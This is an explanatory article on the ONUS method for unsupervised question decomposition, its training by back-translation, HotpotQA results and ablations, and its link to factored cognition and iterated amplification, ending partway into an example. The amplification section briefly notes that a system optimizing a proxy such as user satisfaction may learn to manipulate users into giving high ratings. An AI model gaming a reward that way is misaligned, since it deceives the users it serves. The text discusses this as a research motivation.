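# Unsupervised question decomposition (ONUS) and its bearing on factored cognition

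## Factored cognition and the problem of multi-hop questions

Question decomposition is an artificial intelligence technique for answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called ONUS (One-to-N Unsupervised Sequence transduction) that learns to split questions without any human-made examples of a split. An existing question-answering model answers the easier questions, and another model uses those answers to answer the original one. The work is ordinary natural-language processing, tested mainly on a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, noticed it because one family of proposals in their field depends on breaking hard questions into easy ones.

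### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the idea that people or machines can break hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks and then combine the results. The non-profit research group Ought set out the idea in 2018, and its *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could answer some questions, but probably not a technical one from an unfamiliar branch of physics. You could do a good deal more if, during that time, you could hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each also had 15 minutes and whose answers reached you at once. Each of these assistants could then have 100 assistants of their own, and so on down. Two levels already make 10,100 helpers, none of whom works for longer than 15 minutes or needs to know the overall problem. Ought wanted to know which tasks would still be out of reach.

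The result of all this delegation is a tree of questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, work through one about public transport, which runs roughly as follows:

- Which of two designs for a transit system is better?
  - Which design is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of riders does each design serve badly?
    - How often would each system be out of service?
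  - Which design costs less in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

A person with 15 minutes could make some progress on the cost of comparable projects, but hardly any on the top-level question. Combining the answers also takes work, and some of that work involves value judgments, such as how much weight to give a saving now against a maintenance bill in thirty years.

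### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues turned the tree into a way of training AI. Training needs a signal: somebody or something has to supply correct answers, or at least score the attempts. For the transit question nobody can do this well. Human judgement may be far from the best available, and data on how the systems actually fared would arrive ten years late. Developers in this position tend to fall back on a proxy such as user satisfaction, and a system that optimizes the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification builds the signal out of easier questions instead. It involves an overseer, H, and a model in training, X, and one round goes like this:

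1. The overseer receives a question Q and writes a sub-question Q₁ that would help with it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. The overseer reads the answer, writes another sub-question, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. The overseer combines the sub-answers into an answer A to the original question.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to produce A directly from Q.

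The next round uses the improved X. At the start X answers at random, so the only good answers are those the overseer could have given alone. X learns to reproduce these. The overseer can then rely on X for simple subquestions and so answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the overseer working with several copies of X, and the method works as long as this combination answers slightly better than X alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of overseers would have answered, although each round splits a question only one level deep. The finished model answers directly, without producing the tree of subquestions, and may use a method quite unlike the overseer's.

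To save human time, a second model learns from transcripts to imitate the overseer, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining answers, and generates the data on which X trains. The scheme relies on the assumption that an overseer with several copies of X can do better than one copy alone, even if the improvement is small and the split inefficient.

The 2018 experiments had no human overseer. Christiano and colleagues chose five algorithmic tasks and wrote a program to do the splitting for each. In one task the model sees a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of the numbers from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, with no two going to the same place. The question is where a number x ends up after k applications of the rule. The program splits the question in half:

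σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

The question of where 20 applications lead can be answered by asking where 10 lead, and then where 10 more lead from there. The other tasks included finding the distance between two points in a network and working out the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables. Christiano and colleagues compared the method with supervised learning, in which the model trains directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice the computation per question. It called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

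Learning how to split these problems was far easier than learning to solve them from examples. But the splits were a few lines of code, in a notation with a few dozen symbols at most. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn "messy real world decompositions". The imitator did learn to produce sub-questions, but by copying a program that followed a fixed rule. No such rule exists for questions in ordinary English. ONUS addresses the part of the problem that was still open, which is whether a machine can learn to split those questions.

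### Multi-hop questions and HotpotQA

Perez and colleagues open with the question "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires evidence from two or more places. An encyclopedia article on Mencken gives his occupations and one on Camus gives his, but neither is likely to mention the other man. A single-hop question needs only one paragraph or piece of evidence, and question-answering systems of the time were already accurate on simple ones. This made it appealing to replace the Mencken question with two single-hop questions, "What profession does H. L. Mencken have?" and "Who was Albert Camus?"

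The standard benchmark for such questions was HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, *HotpotQA*, 2018). Yang and colleagues paid crowd workers to write its 112,779 questions, each about a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs. For most questions, the first paragraph links to the second, and the reader has to identify something that connects them. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first establish that this is Thom Yorke. Other questions compare two things of the same kind: "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Each question comes with ten paragraphs, including the two the worker saw and eight distractors that a search program picked because their wording resembles the question. The workers also marked the sentences needed for the answer, called supporting facts. About 18,000 mostly single-hop questions form an "easy"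 part of the training data. Only questions that Yang and colleagues classed as hard appear in the test sets and the development set, which researchers use to compare systems while building them.

The usual score is F1, which measures how far the words of the predicted answer overlap with those of the correct one. If p is the share of predicted words that are correct and r is the share of correct words that the prediction includes, then

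F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

multiplied by 100 and averaged over all questions. Suppose the correct answer is "Buddy Hield" and a system returns "Chavano Rainier Buddy Hield". Half the predicted words are right and none is missing, so the score is 67. A stricter measure, exact match, gives the same answer nothing. Crowd workers reached an F1 of 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions, while the model Yang and colleagues built scored about 59 on the test set with distractors.

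Not every question in HotpotQA needs two hops. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand and judged that about 6% could be answered from one paragraph. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, found that shortcuts were much more common. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, only on single-hop questions and had it read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine evidence. It still scored 56.3 F1 on the development set. By their criterion, single-hop models could solve 3,426 of the 7,405 questions there. For example, one question in the dataset asks which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates had the nickname "The Cobra". The paragraph on Dave Parker gives the nickname in its first line, so a system can answer without the paragraph about the Pirates. A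 higher F1 on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a system has combined two facts.

### How earlier systems split questions

Machines were splitting questions well before 2020, but with a great deal of human help. The best-known case is Watson, the system IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes parallel clues from nested ones. A parallel clue gives two independent descriptions of one answer, for example an old word for an annoying child that can also mean a rogue. Watson searches for each description separately and looks for an answer common to both, here "rapscallion". In a nested clue, one part has to be answered first. Asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States then had no diplomatic relations, Watson finds the four countries, then uses them to answer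 the outer question, giving North Korea. Puzzle categories needed special handling, including one in which the two sub-answers had to rhyme ("soccer locker").

Watson used grammatical rules and statistical classifiers to decide whether and where to split a clue. *Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA*, by Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues, describes the rules, which match patterns such as a relative clause that could stand as a separate fact. The paper also describes a problem that any form of factored cognition faces. One clue concerned a man who died in 1801 and whose life story appeared on a DVD with a particular title. If the clue is split in two, the first half specifies only a man who died in 1801, which fits thousands of men. To address this, Watson attached the names and dates from the rest of the clue to each part as background, which helps but leaves the parts less independent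 than they look.

By 2019 the leading example on HotpotQA was DecompRC. Min and colleagues observed that a sub-question is often a lightly edited stretch of the original, so their system learns where to cut the original instead of writing new questions. For example, one question is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" For every word, a model based on BERT estimates the probability that it is the start of the inner phrase, the main noun, or the end, and DecompRC picks the three points, in order, with the highest joint probability. Fixed rules then produce "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?" and a second question asking which team that player plays for, with a blank for the first answer.

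DecompRC has a separate procedure for each kind of question. Min and colleagues labelled 200 "bridging" questions like the one above and 200 "intersection" questions, which ask for something that meets two conditions. Comparison questions needed no new labels but relied on hand-written rules. For "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" the system finds the two names, asks when each was born, and picks the smaller number because "earlier" is on its list of keywords for that operation. For "later" or "taller" it would pick the larger. Perez and colleagues count over 50 such keywords. DecompRC tries the different kinds of split, answers the sub-questions with a single-hop model, and uses another trained model to choose the most promising result. It scored 70.6 F1 on the development set, against 67.1 for a BERT model that was trained on all of HotpotQA and did not split questions.

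In a test on 50 bridging questions, DecompRC scored 69.4 F1 with cut points from a model trained on 400 labels, close to the 70.8 it scored with sub-questions that people had written freely. But 400 labels were enough only because Min and colleagues had reduced the task to marking two or three points in a sentence, and some questions can't be decomposed that way. DecompRC fails on "What country is the Selun located in?" The given paragraphs place the Selun, a mountain, in the canton of St. Gallen, and the canton in Switzerland. A person might first ask which canton the mountain is in, but no part of the original question contains that sub-question. About 8% of the multi-hop questions in a sample that Min and colleagues examined fell outside all three of their types. They also found the loss of context that troubled Watson. When people tried to answer the sub-questions without seeing the original,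 some failed because the first sub-question had several correct answers, only one of which led to the final answer.

A more general splitter would have to write its sub-questions word by word, in whatever terms the problem needed, and models of that period required many good examples to learn this. The web contains millions of questions, but hard questions paired with good splits barely existed. Min and colleagues call such labels expensive, and even for their simple marking task they gave annotators one-to-one tutorials and 100 worked cases. Kalyanpur and colleagues decided against building a reference set of parallel splits to check their rules, partly because the work is "laborious", since someone has to judge whether each question's facts are really independent.

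Perez and colleagues aimed to avoid using those pairs. They call their overall strategy divide-and-conquer, citing Christiano and colleagues for it, and thank Christiano for feedback in their acknowledgements.

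## How the system learns to split questions without examples

ONUS borrows its training method from machine translation. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to translate between languages, such as French and English, using separate collections of text in each language and no example translations. Perez and colleagues treat hard questions as one language and sets of simple questions as the other.

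### Collecting the questions

Perez and colleagues started with about 90,000 hard questions from HotpotQA and 130,000 simple ones from SQuAD 2, where each question concerns a single paragraph. They wanted far more because they were training a network to write text, and because a larger pool of simple questions is more likely to contain some that are relevant to a given hard question.

Perez and colleagues found the questions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Lewis, Denoyer and Riedel (2019), in *Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation*, had already collected over 100 million English questions there, mostly by looking for sentences that start with a question word and end with a question mark. Perez and colleagues used a similar rule, then sorted the results with a FastText classifier, a fast and fairly simple program that labels a text by its words. They trained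 it to distinguish between questions from SQuAD 2, HotpotQA and Common Crawl in general. Web questions labelled as SQuAD joined the simple set, which grew to 10.1 million, and those labelled as HotpotQA joined the hard set, which grew to 2.4 million. "Simple" therefore means "worded like a SQuAD question", since the classifier cannot check whether one paragraph would answer it.

Perez and colleagues built rough splits from the simple questions. They used the mined hard questions in a preliminary stage of general language training, but the final ONUS training used only HotpotQA's own hard questions, because adding the mined ones did not improve the answers.

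### Pseudo-decompositions

The next step pairs each hard question with two simple ones from the pool. Perez and colleagues call the result a pseudo-decomposition. For a hard question q, they look for the pair s₁, s₂ with the highest value of

sim(q, s₁) + sim(q, s₂) − sim(s₁, s₂)

The first two terms reward simple questions that resemble the hard one. The third penalizes pairs that resemble each other, since two versions of the same question would cover only half of q. To measure the similarity of two questions, the program looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each word, adds up the vectors in each question without regard to word order, and compares the directions of the two sums. The score is 1 if the sums point the same way and about 0 if the questions are unrelated.

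Here is an invented example. Let q be the question about the profession that Mencken and Camus have in common, and suppose the pool contains these three candidates:

- A: "What was Albert Camus's profession?" (similarity to q: 0.80)
- B: "What did Albert Camus do for a living?" (0.75)
- C: "Who was H. L. Mencken?" (0.60)

| Pair | Similarity to q, added up | Similarity to each other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
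| A and B | 1.55 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| A and C | 1.40 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| B and C | 1.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The program picks A and C, although B is closer to q than C is. Without the third term, it would have picked A and B, and both questions would have been about Camus.

A pool of 10.1 million questions contains about 51 trillion pairs, far too many to score for each hard question q. The program therefore finds the 1,000 simple questions most similar to q and scores only the 499,500 pairs among them. This can miss the best pair if one of its questions resembles q only slightly.

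The retrieved questions are often about the wrong people or places. To reduce this, the program replaces each name that does not occur in q with a random name of the same type from q, if there is one. This method is crude. For a HotpotQA question about whether the band Coldplay and the singer Pierre Bouvier are from the same country, one half of the pseudo-decomposition asks what "a handful of couples" have in common with "Coldplay, Coldplay, and Pierre Bouvier", and the other half is "Where are the french alps?"

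### Training without trusting the pairs

The obvious next step, ordinary sequence-to-sequence training, would treat each pairing as correct. In this kind of training, a network reads one text and learns to write another. Here it would read q and learn to make the paired split d as probable as possible, by maximizing log p(d | q). It would therefore learn to include the French Alps when splitting a question about Coldplay, and the better it learned, the more faithfully it would reproduce such mistakes.

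Perez and colleagues also tried pairing hard questions with simple ones chosen at random. In that case q contains no information about d, so the best the network can do is write something typical of the whole pool. It wrote "What is the maximum number of students allowed to take part in the program?" for both the Coldplay question and a question about which of two people is older.

ONUS uses the same hard questions and pseudo-decompositions but ignores how they are paired. It trains one network on two kinds of task, both taken from unsupervised translation.

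The first is denoising. The program masks, drops and shuffles some of a text's words, and the network learns to restore the original. The noise is necessary because, as Lample and colleagues point out, a network asked only to reproduce a sentence learns to copy it word by word, and would copy a string of random words just as well. When they removed the noise, their English-to-French BLEU score on image descriptions, which measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text, fell from 27.5 to 16.8. ONUS applies denoising to hard questions and to splits separately, so the network learns what each looks like, for example that a split usually consists of two fairly short questions, but not how to turn one into the other.

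That is the job of back-translation, which runs in both directions. Consider the Coldplay question again.

1. *Starting from the hard question.* The network, as it currently stands, writes a split of q. Early in training this may be poor, perhaps "Where are Coldplay? What is the same country?" The network then practises the reverse task: given this poor split, it has to produce the original q.
2. *Starting from the split.* The network takes the pseudo-decomposition about the couples and the French Alps and writes a single hard question from it, perhaps "What do Coldplay and the French Alps have in common?" It then has to produce the pseudo-decomposition from that question.

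(The network's outputs in both steps are invented.) The exercises maximize log p(q | d̂) and log p(d | q̂), where the inputs d̂ and q̂ are texts the network wrote and the targets q and d come from the collected data.

The second exercise teaches splitting and also avoids the problem of bad pairs. The French Alps still appear in the target, but they are now in the input too, because the network generated the input from that split. The network can therefore learn the general relation between a question and its parts even from a pseudo-decomposition that has little to do with the question it was retrieved for. Perez and colleagues cautiously suggest that this is why ONUS did better than ordinary training.

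As the network gets better at merging questions, it produces more realistic hard questions to train on for splitting, and as it gets better at splitting, it produces more realistic simple questions to train on for merging. Lample and colleagues describe the same effect in translation, where it works as long as the first rough attempts keep some of the meaning. They began with a word-by-word dictionary, which turned a French caption into "a photo a street crowded in city". After three rounds, the system produced "a picture of a crowded street in a city".

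ONUS has no dictionary, but it starts with a language model already trained on English text. In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) had shown that translation improves a great deal if the network first learns to fill in missing words in ordinary text. This raised the best unsupervised result for German to English by more than 9 BLEU. Perez and colleagues took the English model from that work, which had been trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and trained it further on the 2.4 million hard questions and on randomly assembled splits. Half of the model's layers became the part of ONUS that processes the input, and the other half became the part that generates the output. ONUS also has an advantage over a translator because its input and output are both English, so it can often copy a phrase from the question into a sub-question unchanged.

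The network learns to produce text that looks like sub-questions and matches the hard question the way its training examples do. These training tasks don't test whether anyone could answer the sub-questions or whether the answers would be useful.

### When to stop

Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking a model against correct examples it has not seen. Perez and colleagues had no correct splits to check against. Lample and colleagues had faced the same problem in translation. They decided when to stop by translating sentences into the other language and back, then using BLEU to compare the results with the originals. These scores closely tracked real translation quality, with a correlation of 0.95.

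For questions the round trip has a loophole. A translator has to write in the other language's vocabulary, which largely prevents it from repeating its input. ONUS could output the hard question unchanged as its "split", turn that back into the same question, and get a perfect score without splitting anything. Perez and colleagues closed the loophole by multiplying the round-trip score by the share of splits with an acceptable shape. An acceptable split has two sub-questions, neither of which is longer than the original or contains all of its words. If a model had a round-trip score of 90 but only one split in ten was acceptable, it would get 9. A model with a score of 60 and nine acceptable splits in ten would get 54. (These numbers are invented.)

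Training stops when the adjusted score has not risen for three passes through the data. In one run that Perez and colleagues examined, this rule chose the model from the third pass. Its splits led to answers roughly as good as those from the best model, which came from the fifth pass. They could have chosen the stopping point by final answer accuracy instead, but this would have required training a new question-answering model for every candidate and tied the splits to that model.

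### What the splits look like

Perez and colleagues print the output of each method for the Coldplay question:

| Method | First sub-question | Second sub-question |
|---|---|---|
| Random retrieval, no training | In what year did Fermat declare Fermat's little theorem? | When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord? |
| Retrieval by similarity, no training | What do … couples have in common with Coldplay, Coldplay, and Pierre Bouvier? | Where are the french alps? |
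| Ordinary training on random pairs | What is the maximum number of students allowed to take part in the program? | The same question, ending in an endless loop of "the course of" |
| ONUS on random pairs | Why are both Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier from the same country? | What is the purpose of a speech? |
| ONUS on similar pairs | Where are Coldplay and Coldplay from? | What country is Pierre Bouvier from? |
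| DecompRC | Is Coldplay from which country? | Is Pierre Bouvier from which country? |

Only the last two rows contain the questions needed, about the nationality of the band and of the singer. ONUS, which was trained on pseudo-decompositions as bad as the one in the second row, makes a small mistake in the first half of its version, and DecompRC's rules produce awkward wording.

Across the dataset, ONUS produced more natural English than DecompRC. Perez and colleagues measured this with a classifier trained on 25,100 search queries rated for well-formedness, which *Identifying Well-formed Natural Language Questions* (Faruqui and Das, 2018) had published. The classifier accepted 60.9% of ONUS's sub-questions and 32.6% of DecompRC's. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, also assigned the ONUS splits a higher probability. But 60.9% is not especially high, given that a classifier Lewis and colleagues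 trained on the same data accepted 92.3% of the human-written questions in SQuAD. Good grammar also doesn't make a sub-question useful. For a question about which of two people is older, DecompRC produced "Annie Morton is born when?" and ONUS produced "Who is Annie Morton?", which is better English but less to the point.

ONUS can in principle write any sub-question, but in practice it mostly copies words from the original question. Its splits were on average only 8% longer than the original, even though each has to contain two questions. Perez and colleagues call the model "largely extractive" and see this as an advantage, since it rarely introduces unrelated names. They also acknowledge that copying will not work for every complex question. It would probably fail on questions like Min and colleagues' about the Selun, where the useful sub-question appears nowhere in the original.

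ONUS also generates both sub-questions before the first is answered. For a question about the birth year of the king who made the 1925 Birthday Honours, it produces "In which year was the king born?" and "Who made the 1925 birthday honours?" The first does not specify which king. DecompRC starts with the question about the honours, gets the answer George V, and puts that name into its second question. The overseer in iterated amplification can also read one answer before writing the next sub-question.

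The number of sub-questions is fixed as well. Perez and colleagues chose two because most HotpotQA questions involve two steps. Their formula would not have allowed more anyway, because the penalty grows too fast with the number of pairs. Two sub-questions form one pair, three form three, and four form six. In the example above, adding B to the winning pair would lower the score from 1.10 to 0.60. They therefore tried another formula, which picks a set of any size whose vectors add up as closely as possible to the hard question's vector. They tested both formulas by joining two or three simple questions with "and" and checking how high each formula ranked the correct parts. Both did well with two parts. With three, only the new formula worked at all, with a mean reciprocal rank of 30%. This measure is 100% if the correct split always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. On HotpotQA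 itself, the new formula led to slightly worse answers and took longer to compute, so they kept the original.

Perez and colleagues also applied the model trained on HotpotQA to questions about pictures of simple shapes (CLEVR), factual claims to check (FEVER), and questions that correspond to database queries (ComplexWebQuestions). The splits were of mixed quality. They suggest that the model can sometimes split things unlike its training data, but a handful of samples is too few to show how often.

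### What "unsupervised" means here

The splitting is unsupervised because ONUS is never given a hard question paired with a split that a person wrote or approved. But crowd workers wrote the HotpotQA questions, and the program that finds names in the retrieved questions was trained on text that people had labelled. Perez and colleagues also compared versions of the splitter by how well the whole system answered questions on the development set, so correct answers influenced which version they kept, even though the splitter never trained on those answers.

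The later stages depend directly on labelled answers. The model that answers the sub-questions was trained on SQuAD 2 and HotpotQA's easy questions. The recomposition model, which gives the final answer, was trained on the correct answers to all of HotpotQA's training questions.

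## How the sub-questions are answered and combined, and what this gained

After ONUS splits a question, a single-hop question-answering model answers the two sub-questions. The recomposition model then uses those answers to answer the original question. Both models are versions of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT.

### Answering and recombining

Perez and colleagues answer the sub-questions with an ensemble of two RoBERTa models, whose scores they average. Neither model was trained on multi-hop questions. SQuAD supplies only one paragraph with each question, so Perez and colleagues added two irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs when training one of the models. They also dropped about one word in twenty from the training questions to prepare the models for badly worded sub-questions.

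The ensemble reads each of the ten HotpotQA paragraphs separately. In every paragraph it gives each stretch of text s a score l(s) as a possible answer, and gives the paragraph as a whole a score n for containing no answer. The probability of s is proportional to

e^(l(s) − n)

As an invented example, suppose the best candidate in one paragraph scores 6 and that paragraph's no-answer score is 5, while the best candidate in another scores 4 with a no-answer score of 0. The second candidate wins, by e⁴ to e¹, because the first comes from a paragraph that probably doesn't contain an answer.

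The ensemble then returns the whole sentence containing the winning candidate. For the question of whether Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier are from the same country, it returned a sentence describing Coldplay as "a British rock band" and another describing Bouvier as a Canadian singer. The recomposition model received the original question, followed by each sub-question and its sentence, and correctly answered "no".

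The recomposition model also reads the ten paragraphs one at a time, as does the baseline, which is the same RoBERTa model without sub-questions or sub-answers. The baseline therefore never processes the paragraphs on Coldplay and Bouvier together, whereas the recomposition model is given a sentence from each alongside whichever paragraph it is reading. Some of the gain may come from making up for this limitation, and the gain might have been smaller over a baseline that read all the paragraphs at once.

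### Three versions of the test

Perez and colleagues measured F1 on three versions of HotpotQA's development set, which differ in their distractor paragraphs:

- The *original* version has the distractors that Yang and colleagues supplied.
- The *adversarial* version, also called the multi-hop version, includes distractors that Jiang and Bansal built to mislead systems that skip a step.
- The *out-of-domain* version comes from the DecompRC team, who ran the original search procedure again but excluded the paragraphs it had chosen the first time.

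All the scores in this table date from 2020:

| System | Original | Adversarial | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop ensemble alone | 66.7 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Baseline | 77.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| With ONUS splits | 80.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| With DecompRC splits | 79.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 |

ONUS added 3.1 points on the original version, 11.0 on the adversarial one and 10.0 on the out-of-domain one. Every row except the top one shows averages over five training runs, which typically varied by a few tenths of a point. Perez and colleagues tuned the training settings for the baseline and reused them for the other systems, so the tuning did not favour ONUS. The last row shows DecompRC's splits with the same answering and recomposition stages. They did about as well as those from ONUS, and slightly better on the out-of-domain version, but needed human labels and hand-written rules.

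On HotpotQA's hidden test set, ONUS scored 79.34. Two leading systems of the time, SAE and HGN, scored 79.62 and 82.19, but both had also trained on HotpotQA's supporting facts. SAE fell from 80.2 on the original development set to 61.1 on the adversarial version, which has different distractors. HGN fell less, from 82.2 to about 78.9.

### Why the distractors matter

The DecompRC team found that a system can often answer a HotpotQA question without combining two facts. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model that read each HotpotQA paragraph separately. It reached 67.1 F1, close to the best multi-hop systems of early 2019. When they cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1. Graduate students could take shortcuts too. On 200 bridging questions, they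 scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two relevant paragraphs was missing.

Min, Wallace and colleagues then examined 100 bridging questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed multi-hop reasoning. Another 35 were answerable in one step only because the distractors were weak. One of these was about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs had a government position, so a reader could ignore the film. Most of the rest contained redundant information or were single-hop questions.

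*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) found a shortcut of this kind in 26 of 50 bridging questions. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) used an automatic count and found a lower proportion, 151 of 715, but it counted only shortcuts that show up as shared words near the answer.

Jiang and Bansal blocked the shortcuts by adding paragraphs that suggest wrong answers. One example asks for the headquarters city of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services and the city is Mumbai. None of the original distractors mentions a headquarters, so a system can find Mumbai by looking for that word. Jiang and Bansal copied the Tata paragraph, changed Mumbai to Delhi, and gave the company an unrelated name, "Valencia Street Circuit". Now two paragraphs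 mention a headquarters, and only the fact about Warrier's employer shows which is relevant. A strong pre-BERT model answered "Delhi". Its exact-match score across the development set fell from 42.3 to 26.7, and in 96% of the cases where its answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer overlapped an added paragraph.

The ONUS pipeline has an advantage here because, if one sub-question retrieves the sentence about Warrier's job, the recomposition model can use it to identify which of the two company paragraphs matches it. This makes the 11-point gain on the adversarial version better evidence of combining facts than the 3-point gain on the original.

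A large drop on new distractors is still not clean evidence of missing reasoning, because it can also reflect unfamiliarity. The baseline lost 11.8 points on the adversarial version, but it also lost 9.9 on the out-of-domain version, where nobody had designed the distractors to fool it. Training on hard questions had put the baseline 10 points ahead of the single-hop ensemble on the original version, and almost all of that lead disappeared on the other two. Much of what it learned seems to have been specific to the original distractors. Min, Wallace and colleagues saw something similar with their single-paragraph model. Its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 on new distractors chosen to fool it, then recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on distractors of that kind, even though it still could not combine paragraphs.

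### Where the gain comes from

Perez and colleagues retrained the recomposition model with different parts of its extra input removed or replaced, and tested each version on the original development set:

| Extra input to the recomposition model | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 77.0 |
| Sub-questions and answer sentences | 80.1 |
| Answer sentences only | 80.2 |
| Sub-questions and short answers | 77.8 |
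| Sub-questions and a random name from the paragraphs | 76.9 |
| Sub-questions only | 76.9 |

The recomposition model does just as well without the sub-questions in its input. They matter only because the single-hop ensemble uses them to select sentences, much as a search engine uses a query. Short answers alone, such as "British" and "Canadian", produce only about a quarter of the gain from the full sentences.

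Other results suggest that the system mainly benefits from finding evidence. Its final answers are more accurate when the returned sentences are among the supporting facts. The pipeline scores 55.2 F1 at finding those facts without having trained on them, close to the 59.0 of Yang and colleagues' early model, which was trained on them. Perez and colleagues also replaced the ensemble with the DecompRC team's weaker one, which scores about 10 points lower when it answers HotpotQA questions directly. The final score hardly changed, at 79.9, so a weak question-answering model can apparently still find a useful sentence.

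It would be natural to conclude that good sub-questions find good sentences, but sub-questions that have nothing to do with the original also help:

| Source of the sub-questions | Original | Adversarial | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 77.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| Random questions from the pool | 78.4 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| Similar questions from the pool | 78.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary training on random pairs | 77.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
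| Ordinary training on similar pairs | 78.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| ONUS on random pairs | 79.8 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| ONUS on similar pairs | 80.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

Random questions produce about half of the ONUS gain on the adversarial version (5.7 of 11.0 points) and over a third on the out-of-domain version. The model given ordinary training on random pairs kept producing questions about student numbers, yet its sub-questions still add 4.2 points on the adversarial version.

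Name replacement is a possible explanation, but it does not look like the main cause. Perez and colleagues applied this step to the random questions too, so some may have ended up asking about the right person or place. However, none of the six random sub-questions they print contains a name from the question it was paired with. For example, "In what year did Fermat declare Fermat's little theorem?" kept Fermat even though the Coldplay question contained another person's name. Six examples are too few to rule out an effect elsewhere in the data.

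Extra training data is also unlikely to explain the gain. Perez and colleagues describe the baseline as identical to the recomposition model except for the decompositions. They also varied the amount of multi-hop training data, with and without the additional single-hop questions, and found that decompositions helped as long as the model had enough data to reach about 68 F1.

Perez and colleagues attribute the gains from all the methods, including the random one, to the single-hop ensemble, but do not explain how it helps when a sub-question is irrelevant. Perhaps the ensemble tends to return a prominent sentence, such as the first one in an article, when no paragraph answers the sub-question. In Wikipedia that sentence usually says who or what the subject is, which is often the fact a HotpotQA question needs. The recomposition model would then benefit from receiving facts from other paragraphs,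 however they were chosen.

Better sub-questions do add something beyond this. ONUS beats random questions by 1.7 points on the original version, 5.3 on the adversarial one and 6.4 on the out-of-domain one, far more than the variation between training runs. The learning method also matters more than the retrieved pairs, since ONUS does nearly as well when its training pairs are random. But the comparisons lack the simple control of giving the original hard question to the single-hop ensemble and passing on the sentences it returns. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the remaining gain requires splitting the question and how much needs only a relevant query.

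### Which questions and models gained most

Perez and colleagues sorted the original development questions with DecompRC's classifier and compared scores with and without ONUS splits:

| Type | Baseline | With ONUS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 80.1 | 81.7 | 1.6 |
| Comparison | 73.8 | 80.1 | 6.3 |
| Intersection | 79.4 | 82.3 | 2.9 |
| Single-hop | 73.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |

Comparison questions suit the system well because they usually need one fact about each of two named things, and the two searches do not depend on each other. The baseline also has particular trouble with these questions because it cannot read both paragraphs together.

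Bridging questions suit ONUS less well because it writes both sub-questions at once, so the second cannot include the answer to the first. Later work often handles the steps in order. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes a benchmark that chains single-hop questions so that the answer to one identifies the subject of the next. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model answers these single-hop questions one at a time, with earlier answers filled into later questions.

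The gain on bridging questions may be small because the system asks both sub-questions at once, but this is an inference. Another possible explanation is that many of these questions have shortcuts, which may be why the baseline already scores 80.1 on them. The adversarial version allows a rough check. Jiang and Bansal left the comparison questions, about a fifth of the set, unchanged. If the gain on those is again about 6 points, the other four fifths must have gained about 12 for the overall gain to reach 11. The same calculation for the original version gives a gain of only about 2. So splitting seems to help considerably with the other question types once shortcuts are blocked, even though the system asks both sub-questions at once.

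Splitting questions helped stronger recomposition models more. The gain was 1.2 points with the smaller version of BERT (110 million parameters), 2.6 with the larger version (340 million), and 3.1 with RoBERTa, which is about as large but better trained. This is weak evidence against the worry that splitting only helps weak models, since it rests on three models, all tiny by 2026 standards.

### The wrong Terry Richardson

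Perez and colleagues also suggest that sub-questions are "promising for shedding light on why a QA system makes a prediction". One of their printed examples is a good test of this. The question is "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?", and the system handled it as follows:

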